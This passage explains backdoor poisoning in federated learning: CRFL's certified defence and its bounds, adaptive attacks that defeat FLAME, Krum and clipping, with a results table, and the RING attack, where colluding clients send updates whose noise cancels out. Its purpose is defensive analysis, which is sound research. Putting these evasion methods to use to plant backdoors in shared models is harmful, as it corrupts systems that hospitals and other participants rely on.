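A certified defence proves that a particular prediction would have been the same without the attack. *CRFL* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2021) proposed the first general certified defence against backdoors in federated learning. In each round before the last, the server averages the updates, shrinks the result if its parameters are too large, and adds random noise before sending it out. After training, the server makes many noisy copies of the final model and labels each test input with the copies' most common prediction.

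Voting turns a small difference in parameters into a small difference in votes. Suppose the models with and without the attack end at a distance $r$ from each other, and the copies have noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ in each parameter. No label's expected share of the votes can then differ between the two models by more than

$$2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{r}{2\sigma}\right) - 1 ,$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If $r = 0.1\sigma$, this is about 4 percentage points, so a label that leads by more than 8 points keeps its lead. A lead of 50 points is safe up to about $r = 0.64\sigma$.

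The calculation also shows why certificates are hard to obtain for large networks. In a model with a million parameters, the noise vector is about $1{,}000\sigma$ long, so the model must still work with noise roughly 1,600 times as long as the largest difference that a 50-point lead can withstand.

To bound $r$, Xie and colleagues assume that all attackers act in the same single round, train on data with a trigger of limited size and then scale up their updates. The certificate doesn't cover attackers that submit arbitrary updates or return in later rounds. Research on certificates against backdoors continues, for example in *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) and *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (2026).

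### Attackers who know the defence

*Hammer and Anvil* (Fenaux, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gave the backdoor attacker the omniscience that theorists usually give to Byzantine clients. On CIFAR-10 with 20 clients, one such attacker defeated clipping and Krum, and two defeated the outlier filter FLAME.

Whether a backdoor survives may depend on how far the malicious updates lie from the honest ones. Filters and robust aggregation rules stop large deviations, and fine-tuning the finished model on clean data removes backdoors that came from small ones. If a filter stops every deviation above $\delta_1$ and fine-tuning removes every backdoor that came from a deviation below $\delta_2$, an attacker can succeed only with deviations between $\delta_2$ and $\delta_1$. That gap disappears if $\delta_2 \ge \delta_1$.

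To test the combination, they gave the server 2,000 clean images, slightly fewer than an average client has. They count a defence as broken when the backdoor works more than half the time. In the first three rows, the last two columns are for eight attackers, the most they tried. In the other rows, those columns are for the number of attackers that broke the combination.

| Defence | Attackers needed to break it alone | Attackers needed after adding fine-tuning | Backdoor success with fine-tuning (%) | Accuracy with fine-tuning (%) |
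|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | 2 | More than 8 | 13.7 | 74.9 |
| Krum | 1 | More than 8 | 26.9 | 76.0 |
| Multi-Metrics (keeps the 30% of updates with the best distance scores) | 4 | More than 8 | 35.5 | 79.6 |
| Clipping | 1 | 4 | 67.9 | 83.5 |
| Median of group averages | 2 | 2 | 84.7 | 79.1 |

Three combinations withstood eight attackers, but a backdoor that works 35.5% of the time could still be valuable to an attacker. The combinations also lowered accuracy by roughly five to ten points compared with an undefended model under the same attack. These tests support the conjecture that the gap closes, but do not prove it. The attackers targeted each filter and did not separately optimise against fine-tuning, because Fenaux and colleagues argue that the best attack on the filter is also the best attack on the combination.

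Noise can also help the attacker. Honest clients sometimes add random noise to their updates to protect privacy, which makes every update look unusual. *Your Privacy My Cloak* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces an attack called RING, in which malicious clients add noise that cancels out. In the simplest case, two clients want to contribute the same malicious vector $b$. One sends $b + u$ and the other sends $b - u$, where $u$ is a large random vector. Each update looks like an honest client's noisy update, but the two add up to exactly $2b$.

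Across four image and text datasets and six defences, the backdoor worked 90.3% of the time on average. All the countermeasures Li and colleagues tried reduced accuracy or privacy. The attack needs at least two malicious clients in the same round, and it exploits noise that clients add themselves. Attackers cannot cancel noise that the server adds after averaging, as in the certified defence.

### What a defender would have to promise

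To exclude a backdoor, a guarantee has to cover individual predictions. Let $y(x; w)$ be the label that a model with parameters $w$ gives input $x$. Let $w^{s}$ be the final model when up to $f$ clients follow a strategy $s$, and $w^{0}$ the final model when they behave honestly. For a set $X$ of inputs, the defender would have to promise that

$$y(x; w^{s}) = y(x; w^{0}) \qquad \text{for every } x \in X \text{ and every strategy } s .$$

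If the operator can list the important inputs in advance, it can test the model on them before deployment and doesn't need a theorem. The theorem's guarantee is valuable for inputs nobody thought to test, including images with an unknown trigger. It would also need a separate guarantee of accuracy, since a model that always gives the same answer satisfies the equation.

Such a guarantee limits what the model can learn even when every client is honest. If no group of $f$ clients can change the label the model gives an input, then $f$ honest clients cannot teach it something that only they know. For example, if only three hospitals treat a rare disease and the guarantee covers three attackers, those hospitals cannot teach the model to recognise the disease.

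Wang and colleagues observed this drawback in an experiment with Krum. They gave one honest client 588 extra, correctly labelled pictures of WOW Airlines planes. Krum kept the attacker's pictures of Southwest planes from influencing the model, but it also rejected the honest client for being too different from the others, and the model then did poorly on WOW planes. Without labelled pictures of its own, a server cannot tell which of the two clients is the attacker.
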